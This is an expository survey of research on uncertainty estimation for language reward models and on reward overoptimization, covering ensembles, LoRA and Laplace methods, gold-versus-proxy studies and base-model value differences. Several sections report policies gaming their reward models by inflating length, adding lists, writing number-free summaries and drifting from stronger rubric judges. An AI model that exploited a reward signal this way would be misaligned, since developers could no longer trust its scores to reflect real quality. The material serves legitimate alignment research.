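In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) ran an early test of whether copies of a reward model disagree more where they make errors. To make each copy, they took the same pretrained language model, a small version of DeepMind's Gopher, replaced its final layer with a new random one, and fine-tuned the whole network on comparisons of summaries. For each copy, they randomly gave each comparison a weight of 2 or 0, with equal probability, so the copy learned from about half the data. This may make it fit the full dataset worse, so a developer should check that it is still plausible before including it in the set.

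They hoped to use the disagreement to decide which comparisons people should label, since labeling 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each takes more than four years of full-time work. Their method repeatedly drew 16 random pairs and picked the one on which the copies' predictions varied most, until it had 4,096 pairs. The resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen pairs. Two other selection rules also failed to beat random choice. In an earlier study of simulated robots and Atari games, a similar method helped in about three quarters of tasks.

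To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained an "oracle" model on the full dataset and used it to label data for new ensembles, which let them calculate the exact error of each prediction. The rank correlation between the copies' disagreement and their error was 0.25 with three copies and 0.36 with 42. Resampling the data made no significant difference. The ensemble's average predictions were nevertheless well calibrated, meaning that it was right about 80% of the time when it gave a probability of 80%. Good calibration is therefore weak evidence that an ensemble's copies disagree most where their predictions are least accurate.

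A correlation of 0.36 is low, but even an ideal method would fall well short of 1, because uncertainty determines only the typical size of an error. Suppose the errors are normally distributed and their variances typically lie within a factor of 2.7 of the average. Even if a method estimated every variance exactly, its estimates would have a correlation of only about 0.4 with the squared errors on a logarithmic scale.

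Gleave and Irving suspected that their copies were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues avoid this by varying the pretraining seed, which requires pretraining every ensemble member separately.

### Several heads on one model

A reward model turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, the embedding z. Its output layer, or *head*, then usually computes the reward as a weighted sum, r = θ · z. Heads on the same frozen model differ only in their weights θ, so each head must give the same score to any two responses with the same embedding. If one answer recommends a safe dose of a drug and another a dangerous dose, but their embeddings are nearly identical, every head will score the two answers about equally.

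Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, used such heads to measure how much reward models vary. They describe ten identically configured models trained independently on the same data, but according to their appendix, these were ten heads on a single copy of Gemma 2B. They first trained the whole model with one head on about 50,000 comparisons, which took 51 hours. They then added nine heads, froze the rest of the model and trained all ten heads for another seven hours. The ensemble takes up 9.34 GB, compared with about 90 GB for ten full models.

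The heads gave markedly different rewards to the same responses. On test pairs from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, the variance across heads ranged from 3 to 14. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024), which appears to use the same ten heads, reports a median variance of 3.81 for chat and 5.14 for safety, on a scale from 1 to 20. A variance of 4 means that the heads' scores typically lie about 2 points from their average.

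These figures are for raw scores. Banerjee and colleagues mention no step that centres the scores or puts them on a common scale, so the variance includes the arbitrary constant that each head can add to all its scores for a prompt.

Subtracting the rejected response's score from the accepted response's score removes the constant. The variance of this difference averaged 2.37 for chat and 0.09 for reasoning. If the scores of rejected responses vary as much as those of accepted responses, about 70% of the raw variance for chat and 99% for reasoning is shared by both responses and cannot affect a choice between them.

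The remaining variation for chat is substantial, since a standard deviation of 1.5 in the gap is enough to move a predicted preference from 50% to 82%. Banerjee and colleagues interpret this variation as real disagreement about preferences, but differences of scale could also produce it. If one head's scores are a scaled-up copy of another's, the gaps differ but the rankings are identical. Counting how often two heads rank a pair in opposite orders would distinguish between these explanations.

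Some of the spread may also come from stopping training early. The Bradley-Terry loss is convex for a linear head on fixed features, so with the same data and a small penalty on large weights, all ten heads would eventually reach the same θ. Here they trained for half a pass through the data at a low learning rate. Under these settings, the AdamW optimizer would typically move each weight by at most about 0.01, which is no more than the usual size of the random starting weights. The variances may therefore reflect initialization more than ambiguity in the data.

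Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained the shared model instead of freezing it in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*. They compared three heads on one model with three separate reward models. In each case, they trained a policy on the lowest of the three scores. A larger reward model, standing in for true quality, rated the resulting policies about equally. The shared model needed one pass through the data, while each separate model needed three. Training lets the shared model's features adapt to the task, but the heads still take the same embedding as input, so they cannot disagree about what it leaves out.

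### LoRA adapters

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, lets ensemble members differ in their features as well. It keeps a weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds a correction BA, where B has only a few columns and A has the same number of rows. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 correction has about 131,000 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million. Each member has its own corrections in many layers, so scoring a response takes a separate pass through the network for every member.

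LoRA's B matrix conventionally starts at zero, so every ensemble member begins with the base model's exact features. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary LoRA ensembles gave poor uncertainty estimates, and suspected that their members were too similar. They therefore stacked the members' A matrices and encouraged the result to have a large *nuclear norm* (the sum of a matrix's singular values) relative to the overall size of the weights. This ratio is higher when members use independent directions than when they repeat one another's.

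With five members built on Llama 2 7B, the diverse ensemble reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 71.0% for an ordinary LoRA ensemble and 68.5% for a single fully fine-tuned model. On a smaller model, the three accuracies were within 0.3 points of one another. The reported calibration errors, between 0.48 and 0.52, are hard to interpret. At 70% accuracy, a model that predicted 50% for every pair would have an error of only 0.2. Zhai and colleagues rescaled the gaps so that the largest corresponded to 99% confidence, so the errors do not measure the calibration of the models' original probabilities.

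A test during policy training was more informative. The ordinary ensemble's spread grew rapidly until the policy reached a KL divergence of 50 from where it started. After that, the spread hardly distinguished good responses from those of a policy that had moved too far from its starting point. The diverse ensemble's spread grew steadily throughout.

This gives some support to Gleave and Irving's suspicion about similar copies. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) cites further evidence from earlier work, in which LoRA ensembles helped best-of-n sampling about as much as full ensembles did, while ensembles of final layers helped little. Ahmed and colleagues propose another explanation for the weak result, that summarization is a narrower task than answering open-ended questions. But both Ahmed's group and Zhai's mainly measured calibration and the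 quality of trained policies. Neither repeated the comparison with an oracle, so it remains unclear how much diversity improves the correlation between disagreement and error.

### Estimates from one trained model

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a network. A developer who leaves it on while scoring the same response several times gets slightly different rewards and can use their spread as an uncertainty estimate. This needs only one trained model, but the spread depends on the share of units dropped, which the developer chooses, and is not guaranteed to shrink at the right rate as data accumulate.

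The Laplace approximation derives uncertainty from the shape of the loss around the trained weights. If the loss rises steeply when a weight changes, the data determine that weight well, and if it stays flat, many values are about equally good. For a linear head, the calculation starts from the matrix

H = Σ p(1 − p) · (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI,

where the sum runs over the training comparisons, p is the predicted probability of the recorded choice, and λ sets how strongly the method assumes small weights in advance. The standard deviation of a response's reward is then √(zᵀH⁻¹z). It is small if many training pairs differed in the features that make up z, and large if few did.

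The same matrix describes the Rashomon set of heads. Near the best fit, changing the weights by δ raises the average loss over N comparisons by about δᵀHδ / (2N), leaving aside the small contribution of λ. Let g be the difference between two responses' embeddings. With a tolerance of ε, the plausible head that departs furthest from the best fit changes the gap between their scores by

√(2Nε) · √(gᵀH⁻¹g).

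The second factor is the gap's standard deviation under the Laplace approximation. For 50,000 comparisons and a tolerance of 0.001, the first factor is 10. Heads drawn at random from the approximation would rarely shift the gap by more than two or three standard deviations, so a random ensemble can greatly understate how far two plausible reward models could disagree on a particular pair. A developer worried about a few consequential pairs should search for the most extreme plausible head instead of relying on random draws.

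The methods so far treat the model's features as fixed. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) applies the approximation to the LoRA weights in all layers, about 6 million parameters, after fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues used this method on reward models, replacing the embedding with the gradient of the reward with respect to the adapter weights, which accounts for some uncertainty about the features. The estimate still covers only models close to one trained solution, and separate training runs may reach different solutions.

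Yang and colleagues also combined the two approaches by applying the approximation to each member of an ensemble. They assumed the members' errors were independent, so the variance of the average reward is the sum of the members' variances divided by m². With five equally uncertain members, the standard deviation of the average is less than half that of a single member. But the members learned from the same data, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. The formula also leaves out the differences between the members' scores, which are the main reason for having an ensemble.

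### Models that predict a variance

A reward model can also output an estimate of noise. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) replaces the usual head with one that outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and trains both to match the responses' ratings. The predicted standard deviation is high where similar responses received widely varying ratings. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses predicted distributions to detect "hidden context", meaning anything that affected a rater's choice but is missing from the data, such as who the rater was.

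The difference from an ensemble's spread appears in how the variance of a predicted choice splits:

total variance = variance of the members' probabilities + average of p(1 − p).

The first term is epistemic uncertainty and the second is aleatoric. If two members both give response A a 50% chance of being preferred, the total is 0.25, all of it aleatoric. If one gives 10% and the other 90%, the total is still 0.25, but 0.16 of it is epistemic. A single model that predicted 50% in both cases would not show this difference.

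Comparisons alone provide little information about the variance of a reward. A reward gap of 2 points with noise of standard deviation 2 predicts that about 77% of raters will choose the better response, and so does a gap of 1.2 points with no added noise. Direct ratings avoid much of this problem because repeated or similar ratings show the scatter. *RewardUQ*, like most work on reward models, assumes that the reward has no noise and that all randomness comes from the rater's choice.

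Predicted variances are also unreliable on unfamiliar material, because the model has to extrapolate the variance as well as the reward. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* therefore uses several such models to estimate epistemic uncertainty. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) is more favorable to a single model. It tests uncertainty estimates by reversing some training labels and by moving to unfamiliar domains. It reports that its own method detected the uncertainty from both changes, while two ensemble methods gave nearly the same uncertainty in every domain. This result is a problem for those ensembles, but a predicted variance still doesn't measure how many reward models fit the data.

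*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) combines the two signals to choose which reasoning steps to label and finds them complementary.

### Comparing the methods

*RewardUQ* tests four methods under the same procedure: 20 small neural-network heads on a frozen model, eight LoRA adapters, dropout with 20 random masks, and a linear head with the Laplace approximation. The dropout version uses the implicit reward of a policy trained by direct preference optimization. Training penalizes the small heads for moving away from their random starting weights. This penalty keeps the heads different from one another where the data only weakly constrain them, and the data outweigh it elsewhere.

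The researchers chose settings on UltraFeedback, a set of about 62,000 comparisons, and tested the results on RewardBench. They also trained on two other datasets, of about 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons. The base models were either Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or Skywork reward models with up to 8 billion parameters, already trained on about 26 million comparisons. LoRA and dropout required more computation, so the researchers tested them only on models with up to 4 billion parameters.

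Each method gives a reward r and an uncertainty u, which form an interval r ± k · u. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses do not overlap. The *confident-correct* rate is the share of all pairs that the model orders correctly with confidence, and the *confident-wrong* rate is the share that it orders wrongly with confidence. *RewardUQ* combines them into the score

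C₊ / (T + 0.2F) − C₋ / (F + 0.2T),

where T and F are the numbers of correct and wrong predictions, and C₊ and C₋ are the numbers of each that are confident. Suppose a model orders 800 of 1,000 pairs correctly, 400 of them confidently, and is confident about 20 of its 200 mistakes. Its confident-correct rate is 40%, its confident-wrong rate is 2%, and its score is 0.42.

Using a separate interval for each response's score can make a model look less certain than it is. Suppose each score has a standard deviation of 2 across an ensemble, and the two scores have a correlation of 0.9 because the ensemble members differ mainly by a constant. With k = 2, the scores must be 8 points apart for the intervals not to overlap, but twice the standard deviation of the gap is only about 1.8. *RewardUQ* reduces this problem in its head and LoRA ensembles by using Eisenstein and colleagues' centring penalty,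 which it calls crucial.

The width of the intervals also varies by method. *RewardUQ* sets k to 2 for the small heads and dropout but to 0.5 for the Laplace method. To save computation, it replaces p(1 − p) in H with 1. Since p(1 − p) is never above 0.25, this at least halves the estimated uncertainty wherever the data outweigh the starting assumption. The Laplace intervals are therefore much narrower than they should be in theory, which makes both correct and wrong confident predictions more common. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) avoids the choice of k by ranking test cases by uncertainty and measuring the error on the least uncertain half.

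*RewardUQ* uses two measures of calibration. Expected calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual frequency, computed over groups of predictions with similar probabilities. Bound calibration error uses the ends of the predicted interval instead, and counts a gap only when the actual frequency is above the upper bound or below the lower bound, such as when the upper bound is 70% for choices that raters make 75% of the time. An interval from 0% to 100% would have no bound error, so this measure is useful only alongside the confident-correct rate.

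The Laplace method scored highest in most settings but fell behind the small heads when trained on UltraFeedback. The size of the base model and its earlier training mattered most. Both frozen-model methods did much better on Skywork models than on general Qwen3 models, where LoRA and dropout outperformed them. Larger models were usually more accurate, but their combined scores improved less and less as size increased, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. Calibration differed little between methods. The calibration error was typically below 0.10 and the bound error below 0.04, though the bound error rose sharply for small heads on the largest general model.

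These results compare uncertainty estimates on a fixed test set, without testing their use in selecting responses or training a policy. They also don't justify building every ensemble on the best available reward model. Starting from a Skywork model gives all members better features and more accurate scores, but they also share the judgments it learned from 26 million earlier comparisons. Where those judgments are wrong, all members may assign higher scores to the wrong response, with little uncertainty.

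## How optimization widens disagreement

RewardBench and similar test sets consist of responses that existed before the policy's training began. Training moves the policy toward the responses its reward model scores highest, and a second model that agreed with the first on the test set may disagree sharply with it on these new responses. One reason is that the policy can produce responses unlike any in the preference data, and the data barely constrain how the models score them. Another is that choosing responses for their high scores tends to pick ones the reward model overrates, even if they resemble the data.

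### Responses unlike the data

Eisenstein and colleagues call reward models *underspecified*, meaning that models trained the same way perform about equally well on familiar data but differ elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answer length. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, a reward model may reward length without limit, even though extra length eventually stops helping.

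Two plausible reward models can agree on nearly all of the reference policy's responses but disagree about much longer ones. Let x be an answer's length, measured in standard deviations from the reference policy's average, and suppose x is normally distributed. One model scores r₁ = x. The other scores r₂ = x − 0.1x², so it prefers longer answers only up to x = 5, a length that the reference policy exceeds about once in 3.5 million responses. The models rank fewer than one in a trillion pairs of the policy's responses differently, so test accuracy cannot distinguish them. If one model describes raters correctly, the other's Bradley-Terry loss is only about 0.002 higher.

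If we train a policy against r₁ with a KL penalty, the formula for the optimal policy implies that its answers have an average length of 1/β and vary in length as much as before.

| β | KL from the reference policy | Gain in average r₁ | Gain in average r₂ | Correlation of r₁ and r₂ on the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.97 |
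| 0.2 | 12.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0.125 | 32 | 8 | 1.6 | −0.97 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 10 | 0 | −0.99 |

As β decreases, both models' average scores rise until β reaches 0.2. Below 0.2, r₁'s average keeps rising while r₂'s falls. At β = 0.1, r₂ scores the optimized policy no higher than the reference policy, and the two models rank the optimized policy's responses in nearly opposite orders.

A general rule lies behind the table. Write s for 1/β, the strength of optimization. Differentiating the average scores under the optimal policy π gives

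d E_π[r₁] / ds = Var_π(r₁) and d E_π[r₂] / ds = Cov_π(r₁, r₂).

Stronger optimization against r₁ therefore raises the average r₂ score only while the two models' scores covary positively on the responses the current policy produces. Their covariance on the reference policy's responses determines only the effect of the first step.

High accuracy on the original data offers little protection. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model that is accurate, stable and calibrated on historical data, but the option it selects has none of the benefit it predicts. More data of the same kind may not help. If no model in the chosen class can match people's preferences everywhere, the best fit depends on which responses the comparisons cover. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) concludes that training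 may then miss the best policy even with unlimited preference data.

### Selecting overestimates

Disagreement can also grow while the policy produces only familiar responses. Suppose each score is the response's true quality plus an independent error. The highest-scoring of n responses probably has good quality, but it probably also has an error in its favour. Statisticians call this the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. According to *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), the winning score overstates the winner's quality on average by

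(1 − h²) · σ · κ_n,

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real quality, and κ_n is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. This assumes that quality and error both follow normal distributions. With h² = 0.7 and σ = 1, the overstatement is 0.17 for n = 2, 0.53 for n = 16 and 0.97 for n = 1,000.

A second reward model with independent errors will, on average, score the winner at its true quality. The gap between the two models' scores therefore estimates how much the first model overstates the winner's quality. If the models share some of their errors, the gap will be too small an estimate.

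The winner's true quality still rises with n, because it exceeds the average by h² · σ · κ_n. Errors of this kind make the gain smaller than the reward model predicts but never turn it into a loss. Quality can fall only if the errors are worse among the responses that the reward model scores highest. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) shows this by reversing part of an otherwise correct ranking. Reversing either the top or the bottom half misorders a quarter of all pairs, but very strong optimization yields median responses if the top half is reversed and the best responses if the bottom half is.

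### Gold and proxy reward models

Tracking true quality throughout training would require far more human labels than most researchers can afford. Gao and colleagues therefore used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. The gold model labeled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of them. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored its responses with both the proxy and the gold model. Both scores rose at first, but the gold score later peaked and fell while the proxy score kept rising, a pattern they named *overoptimization*.

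With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, the gold score closely followed

d(a − b · d) for best-of-n and d(a − b · log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The length example above has the first form, with a = 1.41 and b = 0.2. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

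"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the decline in gold score mainly to responses outside the proxy's training distribution, because independent errors in the proxy would slow the gold score's rise but not reverse it. Gold scores held up longer with larger proxies. A larger policy gained less from optimization but overoptimized by about the same amount. The KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although the paper warns that this result may depend on its training settings. More preference data also helped, but the paper found no simple formula for how much.

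Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply such a formula. Suppose a developer has M comparisons and permits a KL divergence of K. They prove, in a simplified model, that the gain in true quality is at most

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is now the standard deviation of true quality and p is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. Moving further from the reference policy than the logarithm allows cannot raise this limit. Ten times as much data extends the useful KL divergence by only about 2.3.

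Tests of the formula used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score each proxy reached grew almost linearly with √(log M), with an R² between 0.95 and 0.99. The tests used best-of-n and reweighted samples from the reference policy, without training a policy. The proof also treats the quality of each response as independent of every other, so a comparison gives no information about responses outside it, whereas real reward models do generalize. The limit explains why gains run out, but it doesn't explain why quality then falls.

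### Twenty-five models of equal accuracy

A gold model differs from its proxy partly because the proxy is much smaller. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this size difference by comparing the 25 T5 reward models described earlier, five from each of five pretraining runs. They built a set of 25 for each of three tasks at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The tasks were judging chatbot replies, judging summaries of Reddit posts, and checking whether summaries of news articles were factually consistent. Within each set, test accuracy had a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points.

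In the results for Reddit summaries at the largest size, one model chose the best of n responses and the others scored its choice. Gains are relative to a single random response.

| n | Same choice, shared pretraining | Same choice, different pretraining | Gain by the choosing model's score | Gain by models with shared pretraining | Gain by models with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
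| 2 | 86% | 78% | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| 16 | 57% | 40% | 1.78 | 1.58 | 1.35 |
| 64 | 43% | 26% | 2.21 | 1.96 | 1.68 |

Averaged over all pairs of models, the gap between the gain measured by the model that chose the response and the gain measured by another model equals the best-of-n regret. For models from different pretraining runs, this regret rises from 0.15 at n = 2 to 0.53 at n = 64. But the gain measured by the other models is about 76% of the gain measured by the choosing model at every n in the table, as expected if selection is only picking out independent errors. A developer who followed the wrong model would therefore lose a steady share of the available gain, near 24%, even as the share of prompts on which the models' choices differ rises from 22% to 74%.

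When two reward models share a pretraining run, about 89% of the gain measured by one also appears under the other. A developer who varied only the fine-tuning seed would therefore measure less than half the regret found by varying the pretraining seed.

Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further. Every 2,000 training steps, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per post from the current policy and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The average Spearman correlation fell during training, especially when the KL penalty was weak, and it was lower for pairs from different pretraining runs than for pairs from the same run. The drop during training is the most direct evidence that optimization widens disagreement between equally plausible reward models, but it covers only one task.

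### What averaging the models achieved

If the models make different errors, averaging their scores should cancel some of those errors. Eisenstein and colleagues averaged the scores of five models at a time, which came either from five pretraining runs or from one pretraining run with five fine-tuning seeds. They measured how often a larger T5 reward model scored the selected response higher than one from the reference policy.

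| Task, with the largest reward models | Five pretraining seeds | Five fine-tuning seeds | Single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, best of 64 | 90.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Chatbot replies, best of 32 | 81.6% | 80.5% | 77.9% |

The larger model learned from the same preference data as the smaller ones, so it may share their errors. As a check, the researchers had PaLM 2, a general language model, compare the responses, and it also favoured both kinds of ensemble over single models. The advantage of varying the pretraining seed was statistically significant for summaries but not for chatbot replies.

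The differences were larger in reinforcement learning, particularly with small reward models. For chatbot replies, policies trained against the smallest models received these average scores from the larger T5 model:

| β | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a single reward model, reducing β below 0.1 already did harm. Averaging over models with different pretraining seeds delayed the decline and made it much smaller, but did not prevent it. Coste and colleagues had reported better results for ensembles in 2023, using synthetic rather than human labels.

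Averaging cannot remove an error that every model makes. When chatbots were trained by reinforcement learning, about half of their answers contained a list, both with the ensemble as the reward model and with three of the five individual models. Yet lists appeared in about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the preference data, so raters had shown no preference for them. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original, although raters had only slightly favoured such summaries. Training for factual consistency produced short summaries with few numbers, which contain less that could be wrong, and every member of the ensemble rewarded this.

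Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) likewise warns that different seeds, or even different models, do not guarantee different errors on the responses that optimization finds.

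### Evidence from larger models

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with pretraining seeds on reward models above 3 billion parameters. Newer studies use larger models, but they compare the judge that supplies the training reward with a stronger judge.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports training Qwen3-8B on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini judging its answers against rubrics. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the model's answers to HealthBench-Hard, a difficult set of medical conversations. The scores from both judges rose until about step 240, when Claude's peaked at 31.2%. Claude's scores then declined while GPT-4o-mini's rose to 72%, and the gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points over the run. On science questions, Claude's scores fell about 22 points from their peak. If one judge were stricter by a constant amount,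 the gap would stay the same. It could widen if either judge's errors changed as the policy changed, so the divergence alone does not show which judge is right.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as the reference. At each checkpoint, they measured the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three panel models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The rise on medical questions was about 25 percentage points whether the policy had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters.

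With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. So disagreement need not widen over a training run of ordinary length, at least if the training judge is good enough. But each setup had only one training seed, and the panel's agreement with the training judge did not guarantee better answers. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise.

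These studies show the pattern at larger scale for a weak judge and a strong one. They are weaker evidence about two judges that fit human preferences equally well, and they all use language models rather than people as the reference.

### Measuring disagreement on the current policy

Disagreement measured on a fixed benchmark describes only the start of training. A developer has to keep re-estimating it on the current policy's own responses as the policy changes.

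Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, measured the within-prompt correlation between a judge's scores and an expert's while training Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan research experiments. In both cases the judge was a copy of the model being trained, and the expert was a stronger Claude model. The correlation fell during training, and tended to fall faster for judges that were easier to overoptimize. Measuring it reliably took about 1,000 responses, for example 16 for each of 60 prompts.

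Retraining the judge on fresh expert feedback raised the correlation again, but the improvement did not always last. When the judge learned only the expert's numerical scores, the policy overoptimized against each new version within 200 steps. Rewriting the judge's instructions after 350 steps usually failed to restore the original correlation. The agreement measured just after a reward model is updated during training may therefore not last.

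The expert's score can fall while the correlation is still positive, as it did in some of Ye and Benton's runs. The covariance rule above assumes that training adjusts the probability of each response separately, but a neural network's update for one response also changes the probabilities of others. An average correlation also gives every prompt equal weight, so it can be positive even if the average covariance is negative.

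A strongly optimized policy's responses may vary too little to reveal disagreement, as the earlier example with responses A and B showed. The developer should therefore also track, for each prompt, how much each reward model's average score has changed from its average under the reference policy. Subtracting the reference average removes the arbitrary constants C(x). In the example, training on r₁ with β = 0.1 raises the average score by half a point under r₁ and lowers it by half a point under r₂.

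## What reward models built on different data and base models disagree about

The 25 T5 models that Eisenstein and colleagues compared differed only in their random seeds. Published reward models also differ in their base models and preference data, and often in their training methods, so a disagreement between two of them can have several causes. A developer who wants to reduce the disagreement needs to know the cause. Disagreement that comes from the preference data may reflect a real difference between the people who supplied the labels, while disagreement that comes from the base model provides no information about what people want, and more preference data may remove it.

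### Ten public models

In 2025, Christian and colleagues scored every one-token answer with ten public reward models. They also compared the models with a human ranking from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between pairs of things, people and concepts from Wikipedia. The site had collected 1.8 million choices from 12,515 users on about 7,500 items. Each reward model scored all the items as answers to the prompt "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

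The average Kendall correlation between two models' rankings of these items was 0.55, so they put about 22% of item pairs in opposite orders. "Unconditional love" came first for five of the ten models, but one put "Sports bra" first and another put the book "Gödel, Escher, Bach" first. The average correlation between a model and the site's users was 0.29, or about 35% of pairs in opposite orders. That figure is a poor measure of the models' accuracy, because the users were volunteers who saw pictures of the items and answered a vaguer question ("Which do you rank higher?").

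Some of the largest gaps between models and users concerned identity groups and sex. Users ranked "Black people" around 200th, while the models ranked it about 6,600th on average, near the bottom of the list. Users ranked "Human sexual activity" 45th, and the models ranked it about 5,900th. Christian and colleagues suspect that such terms appear mostly in the rejected responses of data meant to make models harmless, so reward models learn to penalize the terms themselves. They did not test this explanation, but another of their results fits it. When they searched for the short sequences that a Gemma-based model scored lowest, "Jews" appeared for both the "greatest thing" prompt and a prompt about the worst thing ever. If the model had scored the word low because it treated the group as bad, the score should have risen on the second prompt.

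The models also differed in which groups they penalized most, even the "love" and "freedom" models, which were trained on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model's lowest-scoring tokens included words for violence, slurs, and a plural noun for Black people. The Llama-based model's were mostly fragments of computer code, but they included the ordinary words "homosexual" and "homosexuals". Most developers would want slurs to score low, but a low score for the plain name of a group could teach a chatbot to avoid mentioning that group, and which group it avoids may depend on the base model.

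Ten published models are too few to show how much the base model matters in general. On its own, the base model accounted for 27% of the variation in how similarly the models ranked tokens. But three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion, so the effects of base model and size overlap. When Christian and colleagues included base model, developer, size and RewardBench leaderboard position in one regression, leaderboard position accounted for nearly all the explained variation, and the effect of the base model was no longer statistically significant at the 5% level. Separating these effects requires experiments that change one factor at a time.

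### Changing the base model

Christian and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2026. To measure values, they borrowed two word lists from psychology. One list covers *agency*, meaning individual goals and achievement ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and *communion*, meaning relationships with others ("love", "family", "friendship"). The other covers five moral themes, such as care and authority. They had the ten public reward models score these words as answers to 54 variations on the "greatest thing" and "worst thing" prompts.

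On the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the negative prompts, as it should if the scores reflect values. The difference was medium-sized by the usual statistical standard (a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, compared with five and none for Gemma-based models.

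The results for moral themes were less clear. Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher on positive prompts, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But only the difference for care reversed on negative prompts. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family scored the words higher on both "best" and "worst" prompts, which looks more like a general bias toward certain vocabulary than a moral position.

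The difference was already present in the language models from which developers had built the reward models. Llama gave agency words higher probabilities than Gemma did, relative to communion words, both before and after instruction tuning (training a pretrained model to follow requests). Christian and colleagues then asked what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. By the formula for the optimal policy, this reward is proportional to the difference between the two models' log probabilities. Since that difference can be huge for tokens that neither model would ever produce, they weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

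½(p + q) · (log q − log p),

where p is Gemma's probability for a token and q is Llama's. As a check, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, and the measure recovered all ten. For the smallest pair of models they examined in detail, "Freedom" had the highest value of all 85,517 shared tokens, and "Love" had the second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap usually grew with model size.

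The controlled runs used reward models trained from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the same data, loss and settings. One pair was trained on about 77,000 comparisons collected by Skywork, a developer of reward models. The other pairs were trained on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 comparisons from a separate dataset. In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed during roughly the first third of training, but it did not close. The source of the data had little effect on the final gap, but the amount mattered, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to bring the Llama-based and Gemma-based models close together.

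That number does not apply to every base model. Reward models built on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion words even more than those built on Gemma. The gap between them and Llama-based models had not closed after 106,000 comparisons, and in the Skywork run it seemed to widen. A large gap also remained between public Llama-based and Gemma-based models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developers had used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and Christian and colleagues suggest that it may also preserve the base model's values.

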